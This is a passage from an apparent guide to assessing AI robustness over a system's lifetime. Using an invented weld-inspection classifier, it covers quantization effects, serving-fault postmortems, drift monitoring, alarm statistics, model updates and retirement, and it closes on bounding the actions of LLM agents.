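The conversion looks harmless in normal light, but the performance drop in dim light has risen from 2.5 to 4.2 points, above the limit of 3, and accuracy there is below the required 93%.

To find out why the 43 labels changed, the developer can run the original network on images from the new decoder, then the converted network on images from the old one. If the new decoder alone changes 6 labels and the rounding alone changes 35, the rounding is the main cause. The two numbers needn't add up to 43, because the two changes can cancel out on one weld and together flip the label of another. The developer can then compare the two networks' values after each layer to find where they first differ sharply. Keeping that layer at higher precision may solve the problem, and so may including dim photographs in the sample used to choose its range. If the developer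 uses these welds to tune the conversion, the final check should use new welds.

The 16 labels that changed in normal light are also worth checking. If all nine new errors involve thick plate, the converted network has a weakness that the earlier tests by plate thickness couldn't have revealed.

### How often quantization changes individual answers

The best evidence comes from language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of quantizing them on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13% to 21% of responses changed on three sets of bias tests, even where overall scores did not change significantly.

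Dutta and colleagues explain why gains and losses roughly cancel. A model's top answer usually leads the second-best by less when the model is wrong, so rounding changes wrong answers more easily. In one 4-bit model, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. The weld classifier has only two labels, so any wrong label that changes becomes right.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that two networks label the same photographs correctly. If both are 96% accurate, the share that both label correctly can be anywhere from 92% to 96%. The paper's measurements are less convincing. It reports that quantizing one model changed 31.8% of its decisions on a science quiz, but this figure includes questions that both versions got wrong. The reported accuracies imply that 15.4% of answers switched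 between right and wrong. Accuracy also fell by almost 10 points at 8 bits but barely changed between 8 and 4 bits, so the researchers may have run the original model with different software or settings.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) separated these causes in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They studied two models that, much like the weld classifier, pick one answer from a fixed list. The table shows how many of 2,400 answers changed. An engine is the program that runs the model, and a batch is a group of inputs that the engine processes together.

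| What changed | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Engine | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Precision, from 16 to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Precision, from 16 to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

The 4-bit versions clearly changed the most answers, while the best 8-bit versions were barely distinguishable from the noisiest restarts. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers had become wrong, 430 had become right and 134 had changed from one wrong answer to another.

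These figures come from two related models on one type of computer, and most of the restart figures come from a single repeat. When the researchers started one 4-bit version a third time, the number of differences between pairs of runs ranged from 4 to 22. The factory should therefore repeat its own comparison several times and report the largest difference.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that changing only the engine could shift language-model scores by up to 16.6 points. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that grouping texts into different batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of choices under one 8-bit method. By contrast, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) changed only the device running two families of text classifiers and found no changed labels in 128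 comparisons per family. This is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 2%.

Changed answers matter less if the test closely matches the real task, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. If the factory's test set represents its welds, swapping nine errors for nine others does no extra harm on average. A count of changed labels is therefore more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for deciding whether the system passes.

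The investigation can start with borderline photographs. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the original version of the smaller model they studied was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and that these questions accounted for at least 86% of the changed answers in every quantized version. Confidence can also shift without changing an answer. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) measured such shifts in a 4-bit model that changed only 265 of 9,000 answers about images. The factory should therefore record the network's confidence along with its labels.

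### Three faults in Claude's servers

Much larger systems can have the same kinds of faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how errors in servers and software made the company's Claude language models give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

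The second fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected by this fault or the next.

The third involved precision. To choose the next word, several chips have to identify the same word as the most probable. Some calculations used 16 bits and others 32, so the chips' results could differ, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even turning on debugging tools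 could change its behaviour.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. For example, if a fault spoils 0.8% of the answers in a test of 1,000 questions, the score falls by at most 0.8 points. The standard error for a model that normally scores 80% is about 1.3 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

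Investigation was also slow because privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, symptoms differed between platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes.

The company corrected the routing, reversed the misconfiguration and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable words, which is slightly less efficient. It also added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The last step seems the most important, because a test that bypasses the router can't detect a routing fault. The account is the company's own, but it is unusually specific about what the tests missed.

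### Handing unfamiliar images to a person

Even a correctly installed network will sometimes receive images from outside its domain. The factory can catch some of them with simple rules, such as checks on the light meter and the plate thickness on the order. For the rest it needs a detector, which might measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training photographs and send the weld to an inspector if the distance exceeds a cutoff. The network's confidence isn't enough to identify these images, because it may be very high even for an image outside the domain, such as one of an aluminium weld.

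Suppose 2% of images are out of domain, and the detector catches 90% of them but also raises false alarms on 5% of the others. The share that goes to people is:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%

About 27% of these images (0.018 ÷ 0.067) are out of domain. For 10,000 welds a month, the inspectors receive 670, of which 490 are false alarms. Checking all 670 at three minutes each takes about 34 hours. The inspectors already check roughly 490 welds a month that the network labels "cracked", so the detector could more than double their work. Inspectors who see mostly false alarms may also start approving welds out of habit. The managers can check for this by occasionally adding a known bad weld to the queue.

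Another 20 out-of-domain welds a month get past the detector, and the network labels them even though there is no evidence that it can do so correctly. A stricter cutoff might catch 99% of out-of-domain welds, missing 2 a month instead of 20, but raise false alarms on 20% of normal images. That would mean 1,470 more false alarms a month, or about four hours of inspection for each extra weld caught. The extra inspection could be worthwhile for pressure tanks but not for garden furniture.

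The inspectors' workload can also rise suddenly. If a new supplier's steel pushes the out-of-domain share to 20%, the inspectors will receive 22% of all welds. The factory has to decide in advance whether to slow the line, bring in more inspectors or stop. AESIA says that a system should be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when nobody can adequately guarantee its robustness. Letting the network label the welds that the inspectors can't get to would remove the protection when more welds are out of domain.

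The factory should test the detector again after conversion. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested converted models on questions about what a customer wants. One 8-bit version kept its accuracy on requests that fitted a listed answer, but recognised 0.66 percentage points fewer of those that fitted none. The 4-bit versions changed 2.0% to 2.6% of their answers on requests that fitted none, but only 0.2% on ordinary ones.

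### Shadow running and gradual release

In shadow running, the new system receives real inputs and records its answers, but staff don't use them. At the factory, inspectors continue to examine every weld without seeing the network's labels. This is the best time to count missed cracks, because after release the inspectors will see only the welds that the network or the detector sends them. Random checks of welds labelled "sound" would be a poor substitute. If the network misses 4 cracks a month among some 9,500 such welds, checking 500 of them each month would find a missed crack about once in five months.

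The shadow period has to be long enough to support a decision. In two months, the factory makes about 200 cracked welds. If it allows at most 12 misses, a network that misses 10% of cracks has only a 3% chance of passing, while one that misses 4% has a 94% chance. With one month and 100 cracks, a similarly strict rule would allow 4 misses, and the network that misses 4% would pass only 63% of the time. Even two months can't cover every season, so a summer trial won't reveal winter condensation.

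After that, the network can take over one production line, then several, then all of them, with a waiting period at each step. The team should write down the stopping rules before the first step, for example:

- If the screen attaches a label to the wrong weld, stop at once.
- If the pressure test finds more than eight missed cracks in a month at full production, return to inspecting every weld. A network that misses 4% would average between three and four.
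- If the detector sends more than 10% of a full day's 500 welds to inspectors, hold the release at its current step and investigate.

The last rule works only at full volume. On a single line with 50 welds a day, the share would exceed 10% by chance alone about one day in nine, so the team should use weekly totals there.

Stopping shouldn't depend on finding the cause first. In the 2025 case, Anthropic's engineers couldn't reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but the company reversed the change behind it on that model as well. The factory therefore needs the old procedure ready, with enough inspectors to resume full checks the same day. It also has to keep monitoring after the last step, because the photographs can still drift.

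Each step should use exactly the version that the factory intends to release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further changes that made the programming tool worse in March and April 2026. One was a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch it, partly because an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Another was an instruction to write shorter answers, which passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to put changes that might reduce quality through waiting periods, broader evaluations and gradual release.

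## Monitoring in use, reassessing after changes and retiring the system

A system that passed every test before release can still get worse in use as lamps age, suppliers change their steel and customers revise what they count as a crack. Monitoring means collecting evidence during normal operation that the system still meets its requirements. The draft ISO/IEC standard requires the frequency of monitoring to be based on the risk assessment, with more frequent checks for high-risk systems, but it sets no specific intervals. The weld figures in this section are also invented.

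### What to monitor

The factory has four sources of evidence, and each has a different weakness.

| Source | Example | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness, plate thickness, missing readings | At once | A change may be harmless |
| Outputs | Share of welds labelled "cracked", confidence | At once | Serious errors may barely affect the totals |
| Labelled samples | Inspectors label 200 randomly chosen photographs a week | After a few days | Small samples contain few cracks |
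| Operators' reports | An inspector notices false alarms near a new clamp | Irregularly | Nobody reports an error they can't see |

It is easy to underestimate how weak a sign of declining performance a network's outputs are. About 1% of welds are cracked, and the network labels 4.9% of all welds "cracked", most of them wrongly. If it began to miss half of all cracks, the share labelled "cracked" would fall only to 4.5%, or about two fewer welds a day out of 500.

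Operators' reports are more useful if the factory sorts them by cause. AESIA recommends distinguishing between user errors, system errors and the system's wrong assumptions about its users. If an inspector reports a weld that was labelled wrongly because someone mistyped its thickness, retraining the system won't help. AESIA also suggests logging each problem with its cause, whether the fix was temporary or permanent, and whether it worked.

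Many organisations rely too heavily on reports of harm to monitor their AI systems. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, monitoring in radiology often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. These methods can take a long time to reveal a gradual decline in performance.

### Why a change in inputs need not harm performance

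A network's error rate is an average over the types of input it receives:

error rate = sum over all types of (share of inputs of that type × error rate on that type)

A shift in inputs can raise or lower overall accuracy because it changes the share of each kind of input. In the earlier example, an order for heavy tanks lowered accuracy from 96% to 94.8%, because the network labels 98% of welds on thin plate correctly but only 94% on thick plate. An order for light tanks that put 80% of welds on thin plate would raise accuracy to 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 94 = 97.2%. A program that compares plate thickness with the training data would raise the same alarm for both orders.

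Performance can also fall when the share of each type of input stays the same, because the error rate on one type has risen. This happens with concept drift, where the correct answer changes. Suppose a customer starts to reject cracks shorter than 3 millimetres. If 2% of welds have such a crack and the network labels them all "sound", accuracy falls from 96% to 94%. Monitoring inputs and outputs can't reveal the problem, because the photographs and the network's labels look the same as before.

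In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a way to detect data shifts without labels, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, then simulated its use on later records. Their detector compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, so it didn't need data on who had died.

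The detector found no shift even when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did detect changes in the numbers of two other blood tests at another hospital, where the model also became worse at ranking patients with respiratory diseases by risk. The detector found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with a 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

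An input alarm is therefore a reason to label more photographs, and perhaps to send the unfamiliar welds to an inspector in the meantime. The alarm alone doesn't show that the network has become worse.

### Delayed labels

It often takes a long time to learn whether the network's label was correct. The factory finds most missed cracks in the pressure test, about three weeks after welding. If the network suddenly began to miss half of all cracks, it would miss about 12 a week, or about 35 before the first affected tank reached the test. The test would catch most of them, but the factory would have to repair finished tanks.

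The delay can be even longer in hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examines four systems. Outcomes arrived after one to three days for one that predicts which patients will need intensive care, but after two to eight weeks for one that supports diagnosis.

Early labels can also be misleading. If inspectors confirm obvious cracks the same day but send doubtful welds to a laboratory, the first labels will be for the easy cases. An error rate calculated from them will look too low, so the factory should wait until nearly all of a week's labels are in before judging the system's performance that week.

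Staff could get some answers immediately by sending 20 plates with known cracks down the line each day. A network that missed half of all cracks would miss about ten of these, compared with fewer than one when working normally. Staff need to use varied plates and replace them regularly, because a network could keep recognising the same 20 cracks while missing others.

### An alarm rule

Suppose inspectors label 200 randomly chosen photographs a week, and the factory raises an alarm if the network got at least 14 of them wrong. The normal error rate is 4%, so the expected number of errors is eight. If the errors are independent and the true error rate is p, the probability of an alarm is:

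P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 13

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of 200. The table shows the results for this rule and its two nearest alternatives.

| Alarm at | Error rate still 4% | Error rate 6% | Error rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 errors | 6.0% | 42.4% | 81.8% |
| 14 errors | 3.1% | 31.5% | 73.6% |
| 15 errors | 1.5% | 22.2% | 64.0% |

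With the alarm set at 14, the factory should expect a false alarm in 3.1% of weeks, or between one and two a year. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the chance of an alarm is 73.6% in the first week and 93% within two weeks. Lowering the limit to 13 would catch more real declines but nearly double the false alarms.

The rule is poor at detecting smaller declines, such as a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%. To detect these, the factory could also add up the errors over four weeks. An alarm at 43 errors in 800 photographs has about the same false-alarm probability, roughly 3%, but detects a 6% error rate about 79% of the time instead of 31.5%. The four-week count is slower, so it makes sense to use both rules.

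A more serious weakness is that a random sample of 200 welds contains only about two cracked ones. If the network began to miss half the cracks while its false alarms stayed the same, its overall error rate would rise only from 4% to about 4.5%. The monitoring would then have only a 6.5% chance of raising an alarm each week. The factory therefore needs a separate rule for missed cracks, based on the pressure test and the plates with known cracks.

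Also applying the rule to every product, shift and camera would bring back the problem of many comparisons. With ten groups of 200 photographs each, about 27% of weeks would have at least one false alarm, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Monitoring only a few groups where errors do the most harm, with a higher limit for each, would be better.

When an alarm occurs, somebody should first look at the 14 photographs. If 12 show the same smear on the lens, cleaning it may solve the problem. If the errors have nothing in common, inspectors can label another sample to find out whether the alarm was due to chance. The factory also has to decide who responds. AESIA recommends that a system shut down automatically if nobody reacts to an alert within a period known to be safe.

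### Evidence of decline in use

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, built a model to estimate which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the original version. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUROC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than one without it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic's own documents listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

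This case compares two evaluations rather than two periods, so it doesn't show decline, although people often cite it as an example. Part of the gap between their results may come from the definition of sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's IHPI, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The case is better evidence that buyers should test a model on their own patients.

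A later study also gives no sign that the model got worse over time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, so even the lowest result was slightly above the 0.63 from 2018–19. The two studies differ in patients and methods, so comparing them can't rule out a decline.

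Kopanitsa's study provides more direct evidence. It followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, during which nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. System A predicted which patients would need intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, months 1–6 | AUROC afterwards | Calibration slope before release | Slope, months 1–6 | Slope afterwards |
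|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for other risk levels. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the high estimates are too high and the low ones too low. In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC had hardly changed. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The factory should also check whether labels given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, especially if it uses confidence to decide which welds an inspector sees.

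Missing input readings were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, while changes in the patients' demographics had no clear link with it in any. This suggests that counting missing readings is a useful, low-effort way to monitor a system. But the study can't show that missing data caused the decline, because both could have worsened over the same months for other reasons.

Doctors' responses to the warnings may also explain part of the result. If a model warns of deterioration and doctors then prevent it, the warning looks wrong in the records. All four systems came to overestimate risk on average, as this effect would produce. The study covers a single organisation and excludes systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so it describes what can happen to systems left alone, not how often systems decline.

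The review *High Time for Pathology AI* describes declining performance as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but warns against reading this figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade. The evidence is enough to justify monitoring, but too limited for the factory to estimate how fast its own network is likely to decline.

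### Reassessing after an update

A developer who retrains or replaces a network usually wants to know whether the new version is more accurate. That comparison can hide newly introduced errors. If the developer tests both versions on the same 5,000 welds and errors fall from 200 to 160, some of those 160 errors may be on welds that the old version classified correctly.

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
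|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 4,740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 96.0% to 96.8%, an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new version gets 60 welds wrong that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips and divides them by the total number of cases, giving a rate of 60 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides them by the new version's errors instead, which shows that 60 ÷ 160 = 37.5% of those errors would not have occurred without the update.

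Whether this matters depends on which welds they are. If the 100 corrected errors were false alarms and the 60 new ones are missed cracks, the update makes the tanks more dangerous. The new errors may also fall mainly on one group of customers:

| Plate | Welds | Old errors | Corrected | Newly introduced | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 mm | 4,500 | 170 | 95 | 15 | 90 |
| 9–12 mm | 500 | 30 | 5 | 45 | 70 |
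| All | 5,000 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

For customers who buy tanks made of thick plate, the error rate has risen from 6% to 14%. Because the plate thickness is on every order, the factory could keep the old network for thick plate and use the new one for the rest. This would leave 90 + 30 = 120 errors, fewer than with either network alone. The factory would have to confirm the result on new welds and then maintain two networks.

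Negative flips are common in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates that raised the average accuracy of small open models by 4 to 20 points. On one collection of programming problems, the old models had each solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new model still failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

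The researchers also tried to identify these cases without knowing the correct answers, so that the old model could handle them. No single signal worked for every task and update. They sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model in three examples, and only one showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. The factory's division by thickness is more promising because it uses a known property of the weld instead of a prediction about which model will fail.

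Sometimes the newer version of a model is worse overall. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, then compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under one set of instructions, exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection. With Gemini Flash Lite, agreement rose between versions 3.1 and 3.5, but the newer version wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly. The instructions may have suited the older models better, but that is still a problem for anyone who replaces a model and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

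An update can also weaken robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips" as a separate way an update can go wrong. The factory should therefore repeat the tests with dim light, blur and dirt, and compare the two versions weld by weld under each condition.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests compiling a fixed set of critical cases to make such comparisons between versions routine. At the factory, this set could include every weld with a crack that once led to a leak. The factory might allow no new errors on these welds and at most 1% on the others. A new version that passes should still go through the same gradual release as the first one.

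### Systems that keep learning

Some networks adjust their weights during use. This helps them adapt to new conditions, but training on recent data can overwrite what the network learned earlier. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes this as a dilemma between stability and plasticity, because too much retraining can destabilise a model and too little lets its performance decay. (Stability here means keeping earlier knowledge, not giving the same output under a perturbation.)

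Suppose the weld classifier learns from each month's photographs. The summer photographs show no condensation, so by November the classifier may no longer recognise a crack through a wet lens. This would show up in a test on last winter's photographs but not in a test on recent ones. The ISO/IEC draft therefore requires tests on both the new and the previous data, and a record of the results.

The factory should compare each version with the original release as well as with the version before it. If every monthly update lowers accuracy on the old photographs by half a point, no single update comes near the limit of 3 points, but the total loss after seven months is 3.5 points.

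However, inspectors may need to relabel old photographs before the test. If customers now reject short cracks, for example, a network that has correctly learned the new rule will look worse on photographs labelled under the old one.

The source of the new labels can also bias the network. Suppose inspectors check only the welds that the network labels "cracked", and the network is retrained on their verdicts. It then receives corrections for false alarms but none for missed cracks, and may learn to label fewer welds "cracked". Adding the cracks found in the pressure test and the inspectors' weekly random sample to the training data would reduce this bias.

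Retraining only when there is a reason is often safer. In a simulation, Subasri and colleagues compared updates at fixed intervals with updates triggered by a detected shift, and found that triggered updates significantly improved performance during the pandemic. But *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause before retraining. For example, if a scratched lens made the photographs worse, replacing the lens would probably work better than retraining the network to compensate for the scratch.

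### When to repeat the original assessment

Weekly monitoring covers only a few measurements. A re-evaluation repeats the original assessment, including the perturbation tests, on the current system and the current domain. The factory can schedule one every two or three years, but some events should trigger it earlier:

- A confirmed alarm has no simple cause, or the repair changed the network.
- The domain has changed, for example because the factory now welds 15-millimetre plate.
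- New equipment, such as a different camera, affects every photograph.
- People use the labels for a new purpose, such as deciding which tanks can skip the pressure test.
- A missed crack has caused serious harm.

Some changes need only a partial reassessment. After replacing a lamp with an identical one, a technician can check the light level and compare a few dozen photographs. A new camera affects much more, so the team should repeat all the tests that involve images.

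ISO/IEC requires the team to repeat both the original tests and the assessments made during use, and to document how the network and the domain have changed. The first step is therefore to update the description of the domain. If the factory tested only the original range of plate, the network could pass even though a fifth of the current welds fell outside that range.

The team should then test the network on both the original photographs and new ones. Comparing the two results can help explain a decline:

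| Original photographs | New photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | No important change |
| 96% | 91% | The welds, the camera or the definition of a crack has changed |
| 91% | 91% | The software or the network's weights have changed |
| 91% | 96% | The network has adapted to new conditions and lost earlier abilities |

A difference of up to 1.2 points between the two results means little, because with 2,000 photographs in each set and accuracy near 96%, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

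A test set needs refreshing because it gradually stops representing the welds the factory makes, and because leakage and repeated use can make its score unreliable. But replacing the whole set would make it impossible to compare the new result with earlier ones. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original set unchanged for comparison and base the decision on a new one.

The original set contained 1,000 cracked welds, and the factory finds 100 a month, so collecting that many again for the new set would take ten months. Staff should therefore set aside some photographs of confirmed cracks every month and keep them away from the developers.

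### Retiring the system

Retirement takes more than switching off a computer. The team first has to decide when the system should go. It is easier to agree on the criteria at release than after people have come to depend on the system. The factory might withdraw the network if:

- it misses more than 10% of cracks and the developer can't fix it within a month
- the factory can no longer monitor it, for instance because too few inspectors remain to label the weekly sample
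- the supplier stops maintaining the software
- a successor performs better on every type of weld that matters.

A system can be withdrawn temporarily or in part. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of AI in hospitals, lists recalibrating, retraining, restricting and withdrawing a system as possible responses to a decline, depending on the risk. The factory could start by restricting the network to thin plate. In a more urgent case, hospitals had to deactivate a widely used sepsis alert during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt as the patients changed, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*. That review is about another subject, and its brief second-hand account doesn't explain how the hospitals reached the decision.

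The final assessment that ISO/IEC recommends should document the system's robustness throughout its life. For the weld classifier, the most useful part may be the list of faults. The successor's developers could learn from it that condensation caused errors every winter and that thick plate in dim light remained difficult after two rounds of retraining. They can train on some of the photographs that exposed these faults, but the factory should hold back the rest for testing.

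Other systems may depend on the network in ways that everyone has forgotten. The repair robot acts on its labels, the monthly quality report counts them, and another team may have used them to train its own network. The most dangerous dependency would be a conveyor program that treats a missing label as "sound", because every weld would then pass once the network was off. Staff can find such problems by switching the network off for an hour while inspectors check every weld.

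Before the switch, the factory should run the old and new systems on the same welds and compare their errors one by one, as it would after an update. It can also keep the old network running for a while afterwards without using its labels. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study did this, sending doctors alerts from Epic's new model while the old one calculated scores in the background. The new model was more accurate at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

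The comparison also showed that the new model would create work for hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or received far too many alerts. Even with each site's own threshold, at most about one in four flagged patients developed sepsis. All sites had tuned the new model to their own past patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that uses it without this tuning.

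An old system can stay in use after a better one is released. Epic released the new model in 2022. Citing the company, Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original and 95 were using the new one. They don't explain why, but some hospitals may lack the staff to test and install a replacement, which suggests that a retirement plan needs to include a budget as well as a date.

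The factory remains responsible after the network is retired, because the tanks the network checked may stay in use for decades. If a tank leaks, the factory will need to know which version of the network labelled its welds and with what confidence. If the factory kept the photographs, the labels and a working copy of the network, it could search for other tanks with the same fault.

There is much less evidence about retirement than about earlier stages. ISO/IEC makes only one recommendation about it, with no method or threshold. Chappidi and Singh's collection of abandoned systems helps explain why organisations give up on AI, but it doesn't show whether a final assessment improves the next system. The advice to hand over fault records and test data is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but it is based mainly on reasoning rather than measured results.

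## Applying the stages to general-purpose models and agents

The weld classifier does one job, so the factory could describe its domain on a single page. Suppose the factory now wants help with its paperwork and pays a developer for access to a large language model, a network that responds to requests in ordinary language. The factory connects the model to its inspection notes, its email and the program that orders repairs. The result is an agent, a system that uses other software to work through a task in several steps. A planner can ask it to find out why a tank failed and book the repair. The figures for this assistant are invented.

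### Bounding the actions instead of the inputs

Wording has no scale comparable to light level, which has a permitted minimum. Planners can phrase the same request in countless ways, and a supplier's certificate can contain any text. The model's developer knows even less about the inputs, because other customers use the same model to write poems or teach chemistry.

The factory can still set bounds on what the assistant does. It could allow three types of document, repair orders up to €500 and at most 20 steps per task, and send everything else to a person. An ordinary program between the model and the ordering system can reject any order above €500, whatever the model has read or written. This lets the factory make a global claim about the size of orders, which would be infeasible for the model alone. The program doesn't check whether a €400 order is the right one, so the factory still has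 to test that.

The limit on steps matters because errors accumulate. If the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

### Who can assess what

The factory can't inspect the training data or retrain the model with other seeds, and the developer has never seen the factory's certificates. Developers' safety documents don't cover the factory's use of the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough, excludes companies that build products on those systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns catastrophic and "systemic" risks. The factory therefore has to find out for itself whether an assistant orders the right steel plate.

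A workable division would look like this:

| Task | Model developer | System builder |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | State which languages, text lengths and tools the tests covered | Bound the tasks, documents and actions |
| Test data | Check whether public tests leaked into the training data | Build a private test set from its own records |
| Robustness | Test many kinds of task and publish the rates and number of attempts | Repeat the relevant tests on the finished assistant |
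| Unauthorised actions | Test for them before release | Restrict permissions and log every action |
| Updates | Announce new versions and keep the old one available for a while | Run a fixed set of cases before switching |
| Monitoring | Look for faults that affect many customers | Check a sample of real tasks and report failures |

A failure in the developer's tests is more likely than a pass to hold for the factory's assistant, because a pass may depend on instructions, tools and settings that the factory has changed. If the developer finds that the model confuses two date formats, the factory should assume that its assistant does too until a test shows otherwise.

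Comparisons between models may also carry over. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its main model from September 2026, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. This comparison could help the factory choose between the two models, but the factory can't use it to work out how often jailbreaks would succeed against its own assistant.

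### Reworded requests, long conversations and malicious documents

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi et al., 2025) tested 34 models on reworded versions of every question in six common benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

Average scores can hide much larger effects on individual questions. Meincke and colleagues asked two models each of 198 difficult science questions 100 times per wording (*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, 2025). Asking politely instead of giving an order helped a lot on some questions and hurt on others, but these effects mostly cancelled out in the average.

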